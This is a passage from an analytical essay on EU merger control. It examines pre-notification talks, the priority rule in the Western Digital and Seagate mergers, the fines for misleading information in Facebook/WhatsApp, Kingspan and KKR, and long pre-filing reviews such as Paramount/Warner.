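Western Digital also had to decide how long to continue pre-notification talks without knowing that Seagate might file first. The Commission knew about both mergers from 14 March. Western Digital argued that officials had knowingly let it believe they would judge its deal as a reduction from five suppliers to four, and that they could have hinted otherwise without breaking confidence. The Commission replied that Seagate's plan involved publicly traded companies and was highly market-sensitive. That is a good answer, because even a vague hint to a direct competitor could have revealed the plan. It was also fair to expect Western Digital to know the rule, which the Commission had already applied to package holiday companies in 2007 and satellite navigation companies in 2008, but knowing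 the rule would not have helped it judge whether it could safely answer another week of questions before filing.

### Western Digital's challenge

At first, Western Digital asked the Commission to consider the two mergers in parallel. In its letter of 12 May 2011, it mentioned its own earlier dates only as a fallback and wrote that "much stronger arguments" favoured parallel treatment. On 30 May the Commission opened the in-depth investigation on the assumption that Seagate's merger would go ahead. Western Digital then argued instead that officials should review its deal as if Seagate's did not exist, because it had signed, announced and started talks first. The switch looks opportunistic, but that does not make the later argument wrong.

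The company also argued that the Merger Regulation contains no priority rule and gives the Commission no power to invent one. It claimed a legitimate expectation that the Commission would judge the merger on the market that existed when the company signed the deal, announced it and began pre-notification talks.

The European Commission conceded that the Regulation does not explicitly provide for the rule, but considered it inherent in the system. It cited the duty to examine a notification "as soon as it is received". That duty concerns when officials start work, so it gives little support to a rule about which competitors they count.

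The deadlines are a better argument, because a company that files a harmless merger is entitled to clearance within the legal time limit. The Commission can't delay that clearance just because another company has announced a deal but not yet filed it. This also helps explain how the Commission treated Western Digital. It had already cleared Seagate's merger by the time it decided Western Digital's case on 23 November, so it would have been unrealistic to assume that Samsung was still an independent supplier. In the Commission's view, it didn't matter that the two filings were only a day apart, because only their order counts under the law.

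The national authorities on the advisory committee supported the rule, though one member state disagreed. Stibbe's *Competition* (2011), a law firm's note on pending cases, remarked that the rule can seem arbitrary, depending on the timing of the two deals.

Western Digital asked for access to the file on the Seagate merger, which was making its own case harder, but DG Competition refused. The hearing officer, who protects companies' procedural rights, also refused, because only the companies involved in a merger have a right to its file. According to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer*, the statement of objections relied on only a few documents from the Seagate case, and Western Digital could see non-confidential versions of them in its own file.

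Western Digital also went to court twice. In August 2011, in case T-452/11, it asked the EU's General Court to annul the part of the opening decision that put Seagate first. The Commission objected that companies cannot challenge a decision that merely opens an investigation, and said it would settle priority in its final decision. It is unclear how that action ended. Western Digital challenged the final decision in case T-60/12 but then withdrew. MLex's *General Court* (2012) dates the court's order to 20 September 2012. Because of the withdrawal, the court did not rule on the priority principle in that case.

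The Commission kept the rule in later cases. The most recent one Cook cites is the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, which the Commission decided in March 2017. It is less certain whether any judgment or case since then has changed the rule.

### What other rules would reward

The alternative is to judge both mergers together, regardless of which was filed first. Cook describes this "combined approach" as the Commission's earlier practice in two pairs of mergers, one among accounting firms and one among petrochemical companies. The European Commission disputes part of that history. It had considered a combined market when it opened the investigations, but one of the accounting mergers was withdrawn, and the Commission cleared both petrochemical deals with remedies, without explicitly using the approach in its final decisions. It therefore never had to use the combined approach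 to choose between two mergers.

The Commission also argues that it would not know which merger to choose. If a market can safely lose one competitor but not two, a combined review would show that both mergers can't go ahead unchanged, but the Merger Regulation has no test for deciding which one should. The Commission might then prohibit both, although either would have been acceptable alone. Western Digital argued that several merger control systems outside the EU do not follow the Commission's approach, but the Commission did not discuss them in its reasoning on priority. A combined review would remove the reason to race to file, but it would also let a company damage a rival's merger by filing one of its own.

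Cook suggests giving priority to the merger announced first. That would have put Western Digital ahead by six weeks, and it would protect companies from a rival that negotiates in secret. The Commission dismissed the announcement date as irrelevant and hard to apply objectively, but did not explain in any detail why a public date would be hard to establish. The bigger difficulty is that companies have no deadline for filing. A company could announce a half-prepared deal and hold first place for a year, while a rival that was ready to file had to plan around a merger that might never happen. The Commission could make the place expire if the company did not file within, say, three months, but a case team with many questions could use up that time.

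Priority by signing date would also have favoured Western Digital, and would reward companies for committing quickly. The Commission's objection is stronger here, because a signed agreement can stay secret. A company might file, go through the whole review, and then discover that two competitors had signed an earlier agreement that took priority over its own. In principle this could happen even after the Commission's decision.

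If priority had depended on the date of first contact, Western Digital would have been ahead by four days. A company could also have answered questions for months without losing its place. But the European Commission expects that companies would then contact it long before they had the information needed to file, just to reserve a place. Emailing the merger registry takes little effort, and because the talks are confidential, no competitor could find out that the place was already taken.

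## Facebook/WhatsApp: what companies say before and after the clock starts

A company also risks more by giving the Commission wrong information after it files than before. A false statement in the notification can bring a large fine, but the same statement in an earlier draft is much harder to punish. The best-known example is Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, which the Commission cleared in 2014 after a Phase I review. In 2017, the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during that review.

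### What the 191 days contained

Facebook announced the $19 billion WhatsApp deal on 19 February 2014 and filed it with the Commission on 29 August, 191 days later by Cook's count. Cook suggests that pre-notification talks replaced a Phase II investigation, but he is guessing, since he doesn't know what the companies and officials discussed. The 191 days also make this seem more likely than it is, because the Commission had no power to review the merger for about half of that time.

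The deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, but three countries could review it under their own laws. Enrique Medina, writing for the telecoms company Telefónica, lists Cyprus, Spain and the UK. Facebook asked the Commission to take the case instead. The Register (2014), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Facebook apparently wanted to avoid action by individual countries. The Journal explained at the time that any country competent to review the deal could veto the transfer. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook Seek Antitrust Review Over WhatsApp Acquisition* (2014) shows that by 27 May the Commission had told the national authorities about the request.

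| Date in 2014 | Event | Days since announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Facebook announces the deal | 0 |
| May, by the 27th | Facebook asks for the referral | at most 97 |
| By about 20 June | The time for national objections ends | at most 121 |
| 29 August | Facebook files the merger | 191 |
| 18 September | The Commission sends a formal question about matching accounts | 211 |
| 23 September | Facebook replies | 216 |
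| 3 October | The Commission clears the merger | 226 |

With public holidays, the 15 working days for objections account for three to four weeks, about an eighth of the 191 days. The referral explains more of the wait than this because 10 to 14 weeks had already passed when Facebook requested it. What Facebook did in those weeks is not public, but it may have been preparing the request, discussing it with officials, or waiting for the American authorities, who cleared the deal in April.

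Another 10 to 14 weeks passed between the end of the objection period and the filing. Most of the discussion about competition probably happened then. PYMNTS's *EU* (2014) reported on 10 July, seven weeks before the filing, that the Commission was said to be investigating the deal.

If the talks about competition lasted around three months, they were close to the 90-day average in Cook's figures for normal Phase I cases decided in 2014. The comparison is rough because his average also includes some idle time and Facebook may have started the discussion in the spring. But the 191 days could be twice the length of the informal review.

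The formal review lasted 25 working days, from the first working day after the filing to 3 October, the last day of Phase I. Facebook completed the purchase three days later.

### What Facebook said about matching accounts

People signed in to WhatsApp with a phone number and to Facebook Messenger with a Facebook profile. If Facebook could automatically match phone numbers to profiles, it could connect the two groups of users. This mattered because a messaging app becomes more useful as more people join it. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *European Commission Fines Facebook €110 Million for Providing Misleading Information* (2017), the Commission wanted to know whether combining the accounts would shield Facebook from competition by other messaging apps.

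Facebook told the Commission in its Form CO, filed on 29 August, that it could not match the accounts automatically and reliably. The Commission sent a formal request for information on 18 September, day 14 of the review, and Facebook repeated the statement on 23 September, eight working days before the officials' deadline. Facebook may well have said the same during the talks, but the fine did not depend on that. In its opinion on the fine, the committee of national authorities found one infringement in the Form CO and treated the reply of 23 September separately.

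The subject came up again because Facebook wanted to change its products. The European Commission's hearing officer records that Facebook sent officials a paper about planned improvements on 30 June 2016. These relied on a form of user matching that, according to Facebook, "was not widely available in 2014". Four weeks later the Commission issued a formal decision demanding information, and Facebook handed over internal documents in August. That month, WhatsApp announced new terms of service that allowed Facebook to link phone numbers with Facebook identities. The Commission concluded that automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this at the time.

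In March 2017 Facebook admitted that it had negligently supplied incorrect or misleading information. It maintained that the errors "were not intentional". The Commission found that Facebook had acted "at least negligently", which leaves the question of intent open. The Commission counted Facebook's cooperation in its favour when setting the fine.

The €110 million fine was 2,200 times the largest earlier fine for this kind of breach. Until 2004 the law capped such fines at €50,000, and the new limit was 1% of a company's worldwide turnover. The fine was well under 1% of the $19 billion price of WhatsApp.

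### Why the clearance stood

The Commission can revoke a clearance that is based on incorrect information for which one of the merging companies is responsible. It decided not to revoke this one because in 2014 its officials had also considered what would happen if Facebook could match the accounts, and had still found no competition problem.

The European Commission's *Mergers* (2014), the press release on the clearance, gives some of that reasoning. Many WhatsApp users already used Facebook, so connecting the services would bring Facebook's social network relatively few new members. People also used several messaging apps at once and could easily switch. In online advertising, the Commission expected enough competition to remain whether or not Facebook collected data from WhatsApp users.

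This is convincing as a legal argument, because a decision that would have been the same without the false statement is hardly "based on" it, but less convincing as an account of what officials would have done had they known the truth. An official who has been told that matching is impossible has little reason to spend her last eight days asking how Facebook plans to use it. If Facebook had answered correctly, the Commission might have asked for those plans or opened Phase II, and it might still have cleared the merger.

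In *Facebook/WhatsApp merger* (2017), the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the fine but regretted that the Commission had not reopened the case. The Commission considered the breach serious because Facebook had deprived it of relevant information.

### Which statements carry a penalty

Article 14(1) of the Merger Regulation allows fines of up to 1% of turnover when a company, intentionally or negligently, supplies any of the following:

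- incorrect or misleading information in its notification (point a);
- incorrect or misleading information in reply to a simple request for information under Article 11(2) (point b);
- incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request that the Commission makes by formal decision under Article 11(3) (point c).

Point (a) also covers companies' requests for a referral, so the Commission could already have fined Facebook for a false statement in its request of May 2014. The list does not mention briefing papers, draft forms, meetings or phone calls. *Commission Sends Statement Of Objections To KKR Over Incorrect Information* (2026), a guide by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, likewise describes the duty of accuracy as applying to the notification and "every subsequent reply" to requests for information.

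A false statement that a company makes only in the talks therefore probably carries no fine under Article 14. This is an inference from the wording, and the Facebook case did not test it. There may be an exception if officials send a formal Article 11 request during the talks. The Commission may request the information it needs for its duties under the Merger Regulation, and that description does not limit the power to the period after filing. A false reply to such a request could fall under point (b) or (c). An ordinary email with questions about a draft probably would not count.

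Filing removes much of this protection. Suppose a company tells the case team in April that two of its products cannot work together, and the officials ask it to explain this in the draft, so it adds a paragraph. If an engineer points out in May that the paragraph is wrong, the company can correct it without having broken Article 14. If nobody checks and the company files in June, the same paragraph becomes part of a notification and point (a) applies. A company that has spent months on drafts therefore has good reason to recheck its old answers before it files.

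The rule works less well when a false statement persuades officials to let a company leave information out of the form. During the talks, a company might convince the case team that a particular market is irrelevant, and the team might excuse it from providing data on that market. The final form would then contain little or nothing about the market, and possibly no false statement to punish, even though what the company said in the talks had influenced the review.

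Officials can protect themselves by repeating the important questions in a formal request after filing. The Commission did this with Facebook on 18 September, and the reply became part of the case against the company. A review of 25 working days is too short to repeat every question from several months of talks, so the case team has to guess which answers matter.

Statements from the talks may still be useful as evidence. For the fining case, the Commission opened a new file containing its correspondence with Facebook and WhatsApp from the merger review. An early email could show that a company knew the correct answer before it filed a wrong one, even if the email itself broke no rule.

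### Kingspan and KKR

The Commission has continued to use these powers since the Facebook case. It fined General Electric €52 million in 2019 for incorrect information in a notification, and Sigma-Aldrich €7.5 million in 2021. On 8 October 2026 it fined Kingspan, which makes insulated building panels, €40 million over its planned purchase of a competitor, Trimo. The Commission had reviewed that merger in 2021 and Kingspan later abandoned it, so a company can be fined years after a review even if the deal doesn't go ahead.

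The Commission began with six objections against Kingspan, dropped two, and imposed €10 million for each of the remaining four. Legal 500's *Getting The Process Right* (2026) lists them. Kingspan gave wrong or misleading information about:

- how it tracked the use of one type of panel compared with other products;
- whether it had records of the bids it had won and lost;
- its board members' involvement in the Trimo deal and in other strategic matters;
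- its research and development.

Loyens & Loeff adds that Kingspan sometimes told the Commission that key documents did not exist. Such a statement can do more damage than a wrong market share figure, because officials who believe it will stop looking. Companies and case teams often discuss these subjects before filing, but neither Legal 500 nor Loyens & Loeff says when in the review Kingspan made its statements. The fine therefore doesn't prove that the Commission punishes statements made only in the pre-notification talks. Kingspan has announced an appeal.

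The case against KKR, an investment firm, concerns what it said about the future. KKR notified its purchase of NetCo, which includes the Italian broadband network FiberCop, on 19 April 2024. Other telecoms operators used that network and feared that FiberCop would restrict their access. KKR told the Commission that the operators' long-term contracts would stay in place and that the terms could change only if both sides agreed. The Commission relied on these statements and cleared the deal without conditions on 30 May, in Phase I.

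Operators later complained that FiberCop had unilaterally raised the prices they paid. The Commission opened an investigation in July 2025 and has since sent KKR a statement of objections. It provisionally considers that KKR, at least negligently, gave incorrect or misleading information about the contracts. KKR strongly disagrees and stands by what it submitted.

The timing of KKR's statements is also uncertain, but KKR probably made at least some of them during the formal review. Loyens & Loeff analyses the case under Article 14(1)(b), which covers replies to formal requests. KKR was also responding to concerns raised by other operators, and the Commission would normally question those operators only after filing.

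Under Article 14, the Commission has to show that KKR's information was wrong when KKR gave it. The later price increases are evidence of that, not the alleged offence itself. If the contracts did protect the operators and FiberCop broke them, the statement about their terms may have been accurate. A formal commitment to keep the terms would have been a stronger safeguard, because the Commission could have made it a condition of the clearance. If officials instead accept a reassurance about future conduct, whether before or after filing, they get a statement of fact, and can punish the company only if that statement was false when made.

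KKR's clearance also looks more vulnerable than Facebook's did, because the Commission says the disputed information was key to its approval. Revoking the clearance would reopen the review, and the Commission could order KKR to undo the purchase only if the new review found the merger unlawful. The Commission has revoked a clearance on this ground only once, in the 1999 pharmaceutical merger Sanofi/Synthélabo. It has not indicated that it is considering revoking KKR's.

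## Reviews largely done before filing: Holcim/Lafarge, Omnicom/IPG and Paramount/Warner Bros. Discovery

If a company and the case team talk for long enough before filing, they may do much of the work of a Phase II investigation without the Commission opening one. Cook suspects this happened in the 2014 merger of the cement makers Holcim and Lafarge. Two recent deals followed a similar path. The advertising group Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic Group (IPG), and the film studio owner Paramount Skydance won EU approval to buy Warner Bros. Discovery. The Commission cleared all three deals in Phase I.

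### Three timelines

| | Holcim/Lafarge | Omnicom/IPG | Paramount/Warner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | early April 2014 | about December 2024 | 8 December 2025 (public offer) or 27 February 2026 (merger agreement) |
| Filing | late October 2014 | October 2025 | 2 June 2026 |
| Decision | 15 December 2014 | by early December 2025 | 22 July 2026 |
| Announcement to filing | 204 days | about 10 months | 176 or 95 days |
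| Filing to decision | about 49 days | about 35 days | 50 days |
| Share of the total with a legal deadline | about 19% | about 10% | 22% or 34% |
| Outcome | Phase I, with asset sales | Phase I, no conditions | Phase I, with remedies |

Some of these dates are estimates. For Holcim/Lafarge, Cook gives the 204 days and the date of the decision, 15 December. The companies agreed to sell assets, so the formal review could last up to 35 working days, and counting back from the decision gives approximate dates for the filing and the announcement. Cook doesn't date the first offer to sell assets, so his figures can't show whether the companies and officials had settled the sales before the formal review began, which is the main question about this case.

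Omnicom and IPG must have filed in October 2025, although a law firm's summary on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal articles, gives the date as October 2024. The same summary lists the deal among those the Commission reviewed in the last quarter of 2025, and a Phase I review without remedies lasts only about five weeks. The companies filed ten months after announcing the deal, so they announced it in about December 2024. McDermott took this deal as a sign that complicated mergers need long talks.

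Paramount's percentage depends on which date is taken as the start of the deal. Paramount began making proposals to Warner's board in September 2025, but in early December Warner agreed to sell its studios and streaming business to Netflix. On 8 December, Paramount took a $30-a-share offer directly to Warner's shareholders. Two days later, Paramount (2025) told them in an open letter that it had already "announced the case" to the European Commission, opening the way to pre-notification talks. Warner didn't sign a merger agreement with Paramount until 27 February 2026, according to *Paramount forced to quit UIP within 13 months* (2026), an article on the marketing news site PPC Land.

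The talks may have begun earlier. TheWrap's *Paramount Submits Concessions to Secure WB Merger Approval in Europe* quotes a company statement from around 1 July 2026 that Paramount had been working constructively with the Commission for eight months. That would put the start in early November 2025, a month before the public offer, which is possible because Paramount was already bidding in private by then. But eight months is a round number in a press statement, and it may include contact about a separate EU review of the foreign investment in the deal. The first contact came no later than 10 December, almost six months before the filing.

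For part of that time, Paramount was talking to the Commission about buying Warner while Warner's board wanted a different buyer. Paramount presumably could not get Warner's internal documents or detailed sales data until the two companies were cooperating. The case team may therefore have done little serious work on the deal before March, and the 34% in the table may be more accurate than the 22%.

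### What happened after Paramount filed

The formal review of Paramount's deal was substantive. The dates below come from press reports and from PPC Land, which cites the Commission's case register.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Working day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Paramount files | – |
| 10 June | The Commission publishes a description of the deal | 6 |
| 17 June | An official notice invites comments within ten days | 11 |
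| 22–26 June | Paramount and officials meet to discuss remedies | 14–18 |
| 30 June | Paramount formally offers remedies | 20 |
| 7 July | Original deadline | 25 |
| 22 July | Clearance with remedies | 35 |

Paramount offered commitments on the last day the rules allow in Phase I, and the Commission used all ten extra working days to decide.

The European Commission examined five markets and found a problem in one, the distribution of films to cinemas, according to its press release *Commission approves Paramount's acquisition of Warner, subject to conditions*. Paramount and Universal, a rival studio, distribute their films in 19 European countries through a joint venture called United International Pictures (UIP). After the merger, UIP would have handled Warner's films too. Fewer companies would have supplied films to cinemas, and the studios could have seen more of each other's business.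 The Commission expected cinemas to get worse rental terms as a result.

Paramount promised to give up its stake in UIP in these countries within 13 months of completing the purchase. It also promised that for ten years it would not make a new agreement with Universal to distribute films jointly in Europe, or move films to certain distributors that also work for Universal or Disney. The second promise is meant to stop the companies from recreating the same arrangement.

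Paramount was considering remedies long before it filed, but apparently not the one the Commission eventually required. Reuters' *Paramount seeks EU approval to buy Warner Bros, decision due July 7* (2026) notes that, according to sources in February, the company was prepared to sell minor channels, such as its children's brands. The Commission required no remedy for those channels because it found that streaming services with children's programmes would keep competitive pressure on the merged company's channels. The remedy it required concerned cinemas, and the press did not report it until the fourth week of the formal review.

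The officials may have found the cinema problem by questioning market participants after 2 June, in which case the formal review worked as intended. Or they may have raised it in the spring, and Paramount waited until the last permitted day to offer a remedy it had already prepared. Paramount described its offer as an answer to the Commission's "preliminary assessment" but did not say when it received that assessment. The officials normally share their findings with the companies at a meeting towards the end of Phase I, and the meeting in late June fits that description. The first explanation looks slightly more likely on the public evidence, but a ten-year agreement covering 19 countries is a lot to draft in four weeks, so some of the preparation may well have come earlier.

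### How talks can take the place of Phase II

According to TheWrap's report on Paramount's filing, officials use the added time in Phase II to collect internal documents and extensive economic data, send more detailed questionnaires, and sometimes visit sites. A willing company can supply the documents and data before it files, and no rule stops officials from spending months examining them before the filing.

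Suppose two cement makers have plants that compete in 40 local areas. If officials first see the case on filing day, they have five weeks to study all 40, and they will probably still have doubts about several. If the companies start talking to them in April, officials can work through the areas one at a time and drop the 35 that look harmless. The companies can then work out which plants they would have to sell in the other five. By October there is a finished form, a short list of problems and a draft remedy. In the formal review, officials then only need to ask customers and competitors whether the analysis is right and whether the remedy would work.

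This stretches the idea of a Phase I remedy. The preamble to the Merger Regulation describes such remedies as appropriate where the competition problem is "readily identifiable" and easy to remedy. In the cement example, the problem is easy to identify on the day of filing only because officials have already spent six months identifying it. The remedy is no worse for that and may be better, but the outcome of Phase I is no longer a good guide to how difficult a merger was.

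Some steps happen only in Phase II, so pre-notification talks can't replace them. Before it can prohibit a merger, the Commission must set out its objections in writing and let the companies answer them with access to the evidence. The Commission must also consult the committee of national authorities, as it did before deciding Western Digital's case.

### Why companies may prefer it

Speed is the obvious reason to do most of the review before filing. Holcim and Lafarge needed about 253 days from announcement to decision, while the average for Phase II cases in that period was 337. In a more recent comparison from the Mondaq summary, the Commission cleared Mars's purchase of the snack maker Kellanova without conditions after a Phase II investigation, almost 16 months after the announcement. It also cleared Omnicom's deal without conditions, in about 11 months. The two deals had little in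 common apart from the result, so the five-month difference is only an illustration.

If the Commission had opened a Phase II investigation into Paramount's purchase of Warner on 7 July, the basic 90 working days would have run until mid-November. Paramount had promised Warner's shareholders an extra 25 cents per share for each quarter that the deal remained open after 30 September, and would owe Warner $7 billion if regulators blocked it. TheWrap reported that Paramount privately hoped to complete the purchase as early as July. The company therefore had good reason to offer a remedy that officials would accept quickly, even if it thought it might have won the argument in a longer investigation.

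Phase II also attracts attention, because the Commission announces publicly that it has serious doubts and the merger's opponents then have months to organise. PPC Land argues that authorities in other countries will treat the EU's Phase I clearance as a reference point. This mattered to Paramount, because several American states were preparing to sue and the British government was considering whether to intervene. A company that hears the same doubts in private talks can address them quietly, or drop the merger without a public statement of what was wrong with it.

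Officials also benefit from the arrangement because they can get a remedy without proving in a long decision that the merger is harmful, and they avoid spending most of a year on one case.

### Why this is still a guess

Cook offers the idea only as "one possibility". Because the talks are confidential, he can't tell which companies used this strategy. He also bases the idea on mergers that seemed difficult, had long talks and ended in Phase I. That leaves out mergers that had long talks and still went to Phase II. There were probably many of those, since the Phase II cases filed in 2011–2016 took an average of 127 days from announcement to filing.

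Whether the talks replaced Phase II depends on what would have happened without them, which is hard to know in the Omnicom case. The Commission found that strong competitors such as WPP and Publicis would remain and that advertisers could switch agencies fairly easily. Officials may have needed months of evidence to reach that view, or they might have reached it in five weeks and the companies filed late only because they wanted approvals from other countries first. According to the Mondaq summary, the Commission went through thousands of documents, "if not hundreds of thousands", in both the Omnicom and Mars cases. That range is wide, and the summary doesn't separate the documents officials read before the filing from those they read afterwards.

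Holcim/Lafarge fits the theory best of the three, because the companies had to sell assets to resolve competition concerns and still avoided Phase II. But they may have spent much of the 204 days deciding what to sell, while the case team waited for a draft. Paramount fits less well, for the reasons given above. A draft remedy dated before the filing would settle whether the theory holds in any of these cases, but the Commission doesn't publish such drafts.

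### Who is outside the talks

Whether or not the talks replace Phase II, they involve only the merging companies and the Commission. Everyone else depends on the formal review to take part. In Paramount's case, the main groups had these opportunities:

| Group | First official information from the Commission | Formal chance to comment |
|---|---|---|
| National competition authorities | Copy of the notification, due by 5 June | During the formal review |
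| Competitors and customers | Case listed on the Commission's website, 2 June | Any questionnaires after filing, then the test of the remedies after 30 June |
| General public | Case listed on the Commission's website, 2 June | 17 to 27 June |

All of them had known about the deal itself from the news since December. A competitor or a cinema owner can write to the Commission during the talks, and well-organised groups probably do. But they have to write without being invited, knowing which markets officials are looking at, or seeing what the companies have claimed.

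The European Commission's *Prior notification of a concentration* (2026) officially invited comments only on 17 June, 15 days after the filing, and gave interested parties ten days to respond. By the end of those ten days, Paramount had already met officials to discuss leaving UIP. Someone who used the full period to write about, say, television channels in Poland would have been writing to officials who were already negotiating a solution to a different problem.

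Paramount's remedy was meant to answer concerns from European cinema operators, a source told Reuters in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, *Paramount Skydance offers remedies to secure EU approval for deal* (2026). It isn't known whether the operators raised these concerns before the filing or in reply to questions after it. Either way, they were heard, and they affected the outcome more than one would guess from a notice in the Official Journal.

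Outsiders have less time to judge a remedy than to comment on the merger. The Commission did not publish the details of Paramount's offer, in line with its usual policy. It asked market participants for their views in what it calls a market test, and reports that the feedback was positive. Officials had 15 working days after the offer to run this test, read the replies and write the decision. To judge whether a complicated remedy would work in 19 countries, they have to rely heavily on the people they choose to ask.

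National authorities are in a slightly better position because they receive the whole notification. They can also ask to take over a case, and they learn about it much earlier if the companies request a referral, as Facebook did. But their advisory committee has no formal role in Phase I decisions, so if long talks do keep difficult mergers out of Phase II, the committee has no formal role in those mergers.

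### Can anyone read the papers later?

Merging companies have a right to see the Commission's file on their merger, except for other firms' business secrets and the Commission's internal documents. Under the procedural rules, they get this right after the Commission sends them a statement of objections. The Commission doesn't send one in a merger that ends in Phase I, so the question of what the file contains does not normally come up.

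It is less clear whether early briefing papers and abandoned drafts always become part of the file. The merging companies would rarely mind, since they wrote most of these papers and have copies, but they would care about notes of any early calls between officials and the companies' competitors. The Commission evidently keeps at least some of its correspondence, because it collected its exchanges with Facebook and WhatsApp for the fining case two years later.

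Competitors and customers have no comparable right to see the file. Even Western Digital could not see the file on Seagate's merger, and a cinema owner has a weaker claim. Anyone can ask for documents under the EU's general law on public access, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation. It would probably refuse to release papers that DG Competition has promised to treat in strict confidence.

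An outsider can challenge the clearance in court, as the independent record companies did in the Impala case. But the challenger would work from the published decision, which gives the reasons for accepting the final version of the merger. It might not mention which markets officials dropped during the talks, or why.

### What secrecy protects

The Commission defends the talks as preparation for a formal review, not a replacement for it. Officials can't clear a merger before the companies file, and they still question market participants afterwards. In Paramount's case, they ended up with a remedy that nobody had mentioned publicly before June, and then tested it with outsiders. If the formal questioning had made no difference, the companies would probably have offered the remedy when they filed.

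Confidentiality also has a clear purpose while a deal is secret. If Paramount did contact the Commission in November 2025, it did so before Warner's shareholders knew about the public offer. If the Commission had then asked cinema chains for comments, the market would have learned of the offer and the share price would have moved. Companies that feared such leaks would contact the Commission later and tell it less.

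This argument is much weaker once the companies have announced the deal. Holcim and Lafarge filed 204 days after their announcement, and Omnicom about ten months after its own. Drafts and board papers still contain business secrets, but the talks themselves are hardly secret. DG Competition's guidance already allows officials to contact other firms before a filing if the deal is public, though only as an exception.

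British practice shows that an authority can ask for comments earlier without publishing anyone's drafts. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviews mergers in the UK, was in pre-notification talks about the same deal in the spring of 2026. On its *Paramount / Warner Bros. Discovery merger inquiry* (2026) page, the CMA invited views from any interested party between 13 and 27 April and explained that the formal investigation had not yet started. A British cinema owner could therefore respond to an official request for comments more than two months before a Polish cinema owner could. The page contained little more than the company names, a deadline and an email address, so the invitation can't have revealed much.

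## Attempts to shorten the talks: simpler EU filings and the British 40-day target

The Commission has tried to shorten the talks mainly by asking for less information about simple mergers. In 2025 the British authority, the CMA, instead set itself a target of finishing its own talks within 40 working days. Neither reform created a legal deadline.

### Simpler filings in the EU

Under the EU's simplified procedure, officials generally don't carry out a full market investigation, according to the European Commission. The Commission widened the procedure with packages of measures that took effect in January 2014 and September 2023.

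Under the 2014 rules, a merger between competitors qualified if their combined market share was below 20%, up from 15%. Where one company operated in a market that supplied the other's, the limit was 30%, up from 25%. Competitors with a combined share of up to 50% could also qualify if the merger made the market only slightly more concentrated. Officials measured this by multiplying the two companies' shares and doubling the result, which had to be below 150. A company with 40% of a market could therefore qualify when buying one with 1.5% (2 × 40 × 1.5 = 120), but not one with 2% (2 × 40 × 2 = 160). Mergers between companies that neither competed with nor supplied each other qualified whatever the companies' size.

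The 2023 package kept these limits but lets officials accept higher market shares, up to 25% for mergers between competitors and 35% for mergers between suppliers and customers. It also replaced much of the short form with tick boxes and tables.

Both packages tried to eliminate the talks for the easiest deals. The 2014 rules acknowledged that companies with no competing or related businesses might prefer to file without sending a draft first. The 2023 rules invite those companies, and joint ventures with no business in Europe, to do so.

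The first attempt had little effect. Cook reported in 2017 that case teams still asked for drafts, and by the Commission's own count, fewer than 5% of simplified filings in 2020 came without a draft or within five working days of one. Lawyers may also contribute to this. A cautious lawyer might send a draft even if nobody asked for it, because a declaration of incompleteness would delay her client longer than a round of comments.

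The European Commission nevertheless found, in its *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2021), that more harmless mergers went through the simplified procedure after the 2014 changes, and that this had reduced the burden on companies and officials without weakening enforcement. It saw some room, "albeit possibly limited", to reduce the burden further by changing how it treated certain harmless cases and what information it required. Neither public authorities nor companies generally supported ideas that would have required amending the Merger Regulation itself. The Commission was evaluating its own reform, although it held a public consultation.

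Cook and the Commission can both be right. A company that moves from the long form to the short one saves a lot of work, even if it still has to send a draft. But deals that would have used the short form anyway gained little, since the Commission's average length of talks in simplified cases fell by only a few working days.

Moving deals between procedures also distorts the averages. In Cook's figures for 2010, companies waited on average 81 days to file in normal cases and 58 in simplified ones. If the new rules move a 70-day deal from the normal group to the simplified one, both averages rise even though no deal takes longer, because the normal group loses one of its quicker cases and the simplified group gains a slow one. This may explain part of the increase that Cook found in both groups in 2014, but not all of it, because the average for all cases also rose.

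The evidence on the 2023 package comes mostly from practitioners. Chambers reports that just over 90% of Phase I approvals in 2025 came under the simplified procedure. In 2016 the procedure covered about 70% of filings, so its use has clearly grown, though some of that growth came before 2023. Chambers also tells companies to expect a week or two of talks in simplified cases, while the Commission measured an average of 18 to 19 working days before the reform. That suggests the talks have become shorter, but it compares a lawyer's rule of thumb with a measured average. Companies still skip the talks only in the very simplest deals.

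None of this helps a company with a difficult merger, like those in Dechert's data, because it can't use the short form.

### The draft merger guidelines

The draft guidelines of April 2026 could make the talks longer for difficult mergers, because they give more weight to efficiencies. In Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, lawyers at Slaughter and May say efficiencies are becoming a central pillar of the assessment. Companies would therefore have more reason to argue that their merger has benefits, and DG Competition already advises them to begin that argument before they file.

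Suppose two mobile networks claim that merging would let them extend rural coverage sooner. To check this, the case team needs both companies' investment plans and cost models, and a way to judge whether either company would have built the masts alone. That is a lot to do in a 25-working-day Phase I review, so much of it would probably happen in the talks.

A recent judgment may increase the demand for documents. On 9 September 2026, the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to block Booking's purchase of the flight agency eTraveli. According to Mondaq's *Booking/Etraveli*, the court relied heavily on internal documents and gave less weight to an economic analysis prepared during the merger review. Companies that want to prove a benefit will therefore look for papers that their managers wrote before any lawyer was involved, and officials have good reason to ask for them early.

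The guidelines were still a draft when Mondaq published its article on the judgment. Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul* reports that the Commission planned to clarify some points, including how gains in environmental "resilience" can count in a merger's favour, and then finalise the guidelines by the end of the year.

### Why Britain set a target

The British system puts less pressure on companies than the EU's. Companies don't have to notify a merger, although the CMA can call one in for investigation. They can usually complete the deal without waiting for clearance, but if they complete early, the CMA is likely to order them to keep the businesses separate while it investigates. Once Phase 1 begins, the CMA has 40 working days by law to decide whether the merger needs an in-depth Phase 2 review. The new target for the talks is a separate 40 working days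 before Phase 1 begins.

Cardell (2025), the CMA's chief executive, announced the 40-day target in *New CMA proposals to drive growth, investment and business confidence*. She said the talks lasted 65 working days on average and argued that the CMA should reach clearance decisions faster, since it clears the vast majority of the deals it looks at. She also promised to clear straightforward cases within 25 working days of the start of Phase 1, instead of 35. The government was pressing regulators to support economic growth at the time.

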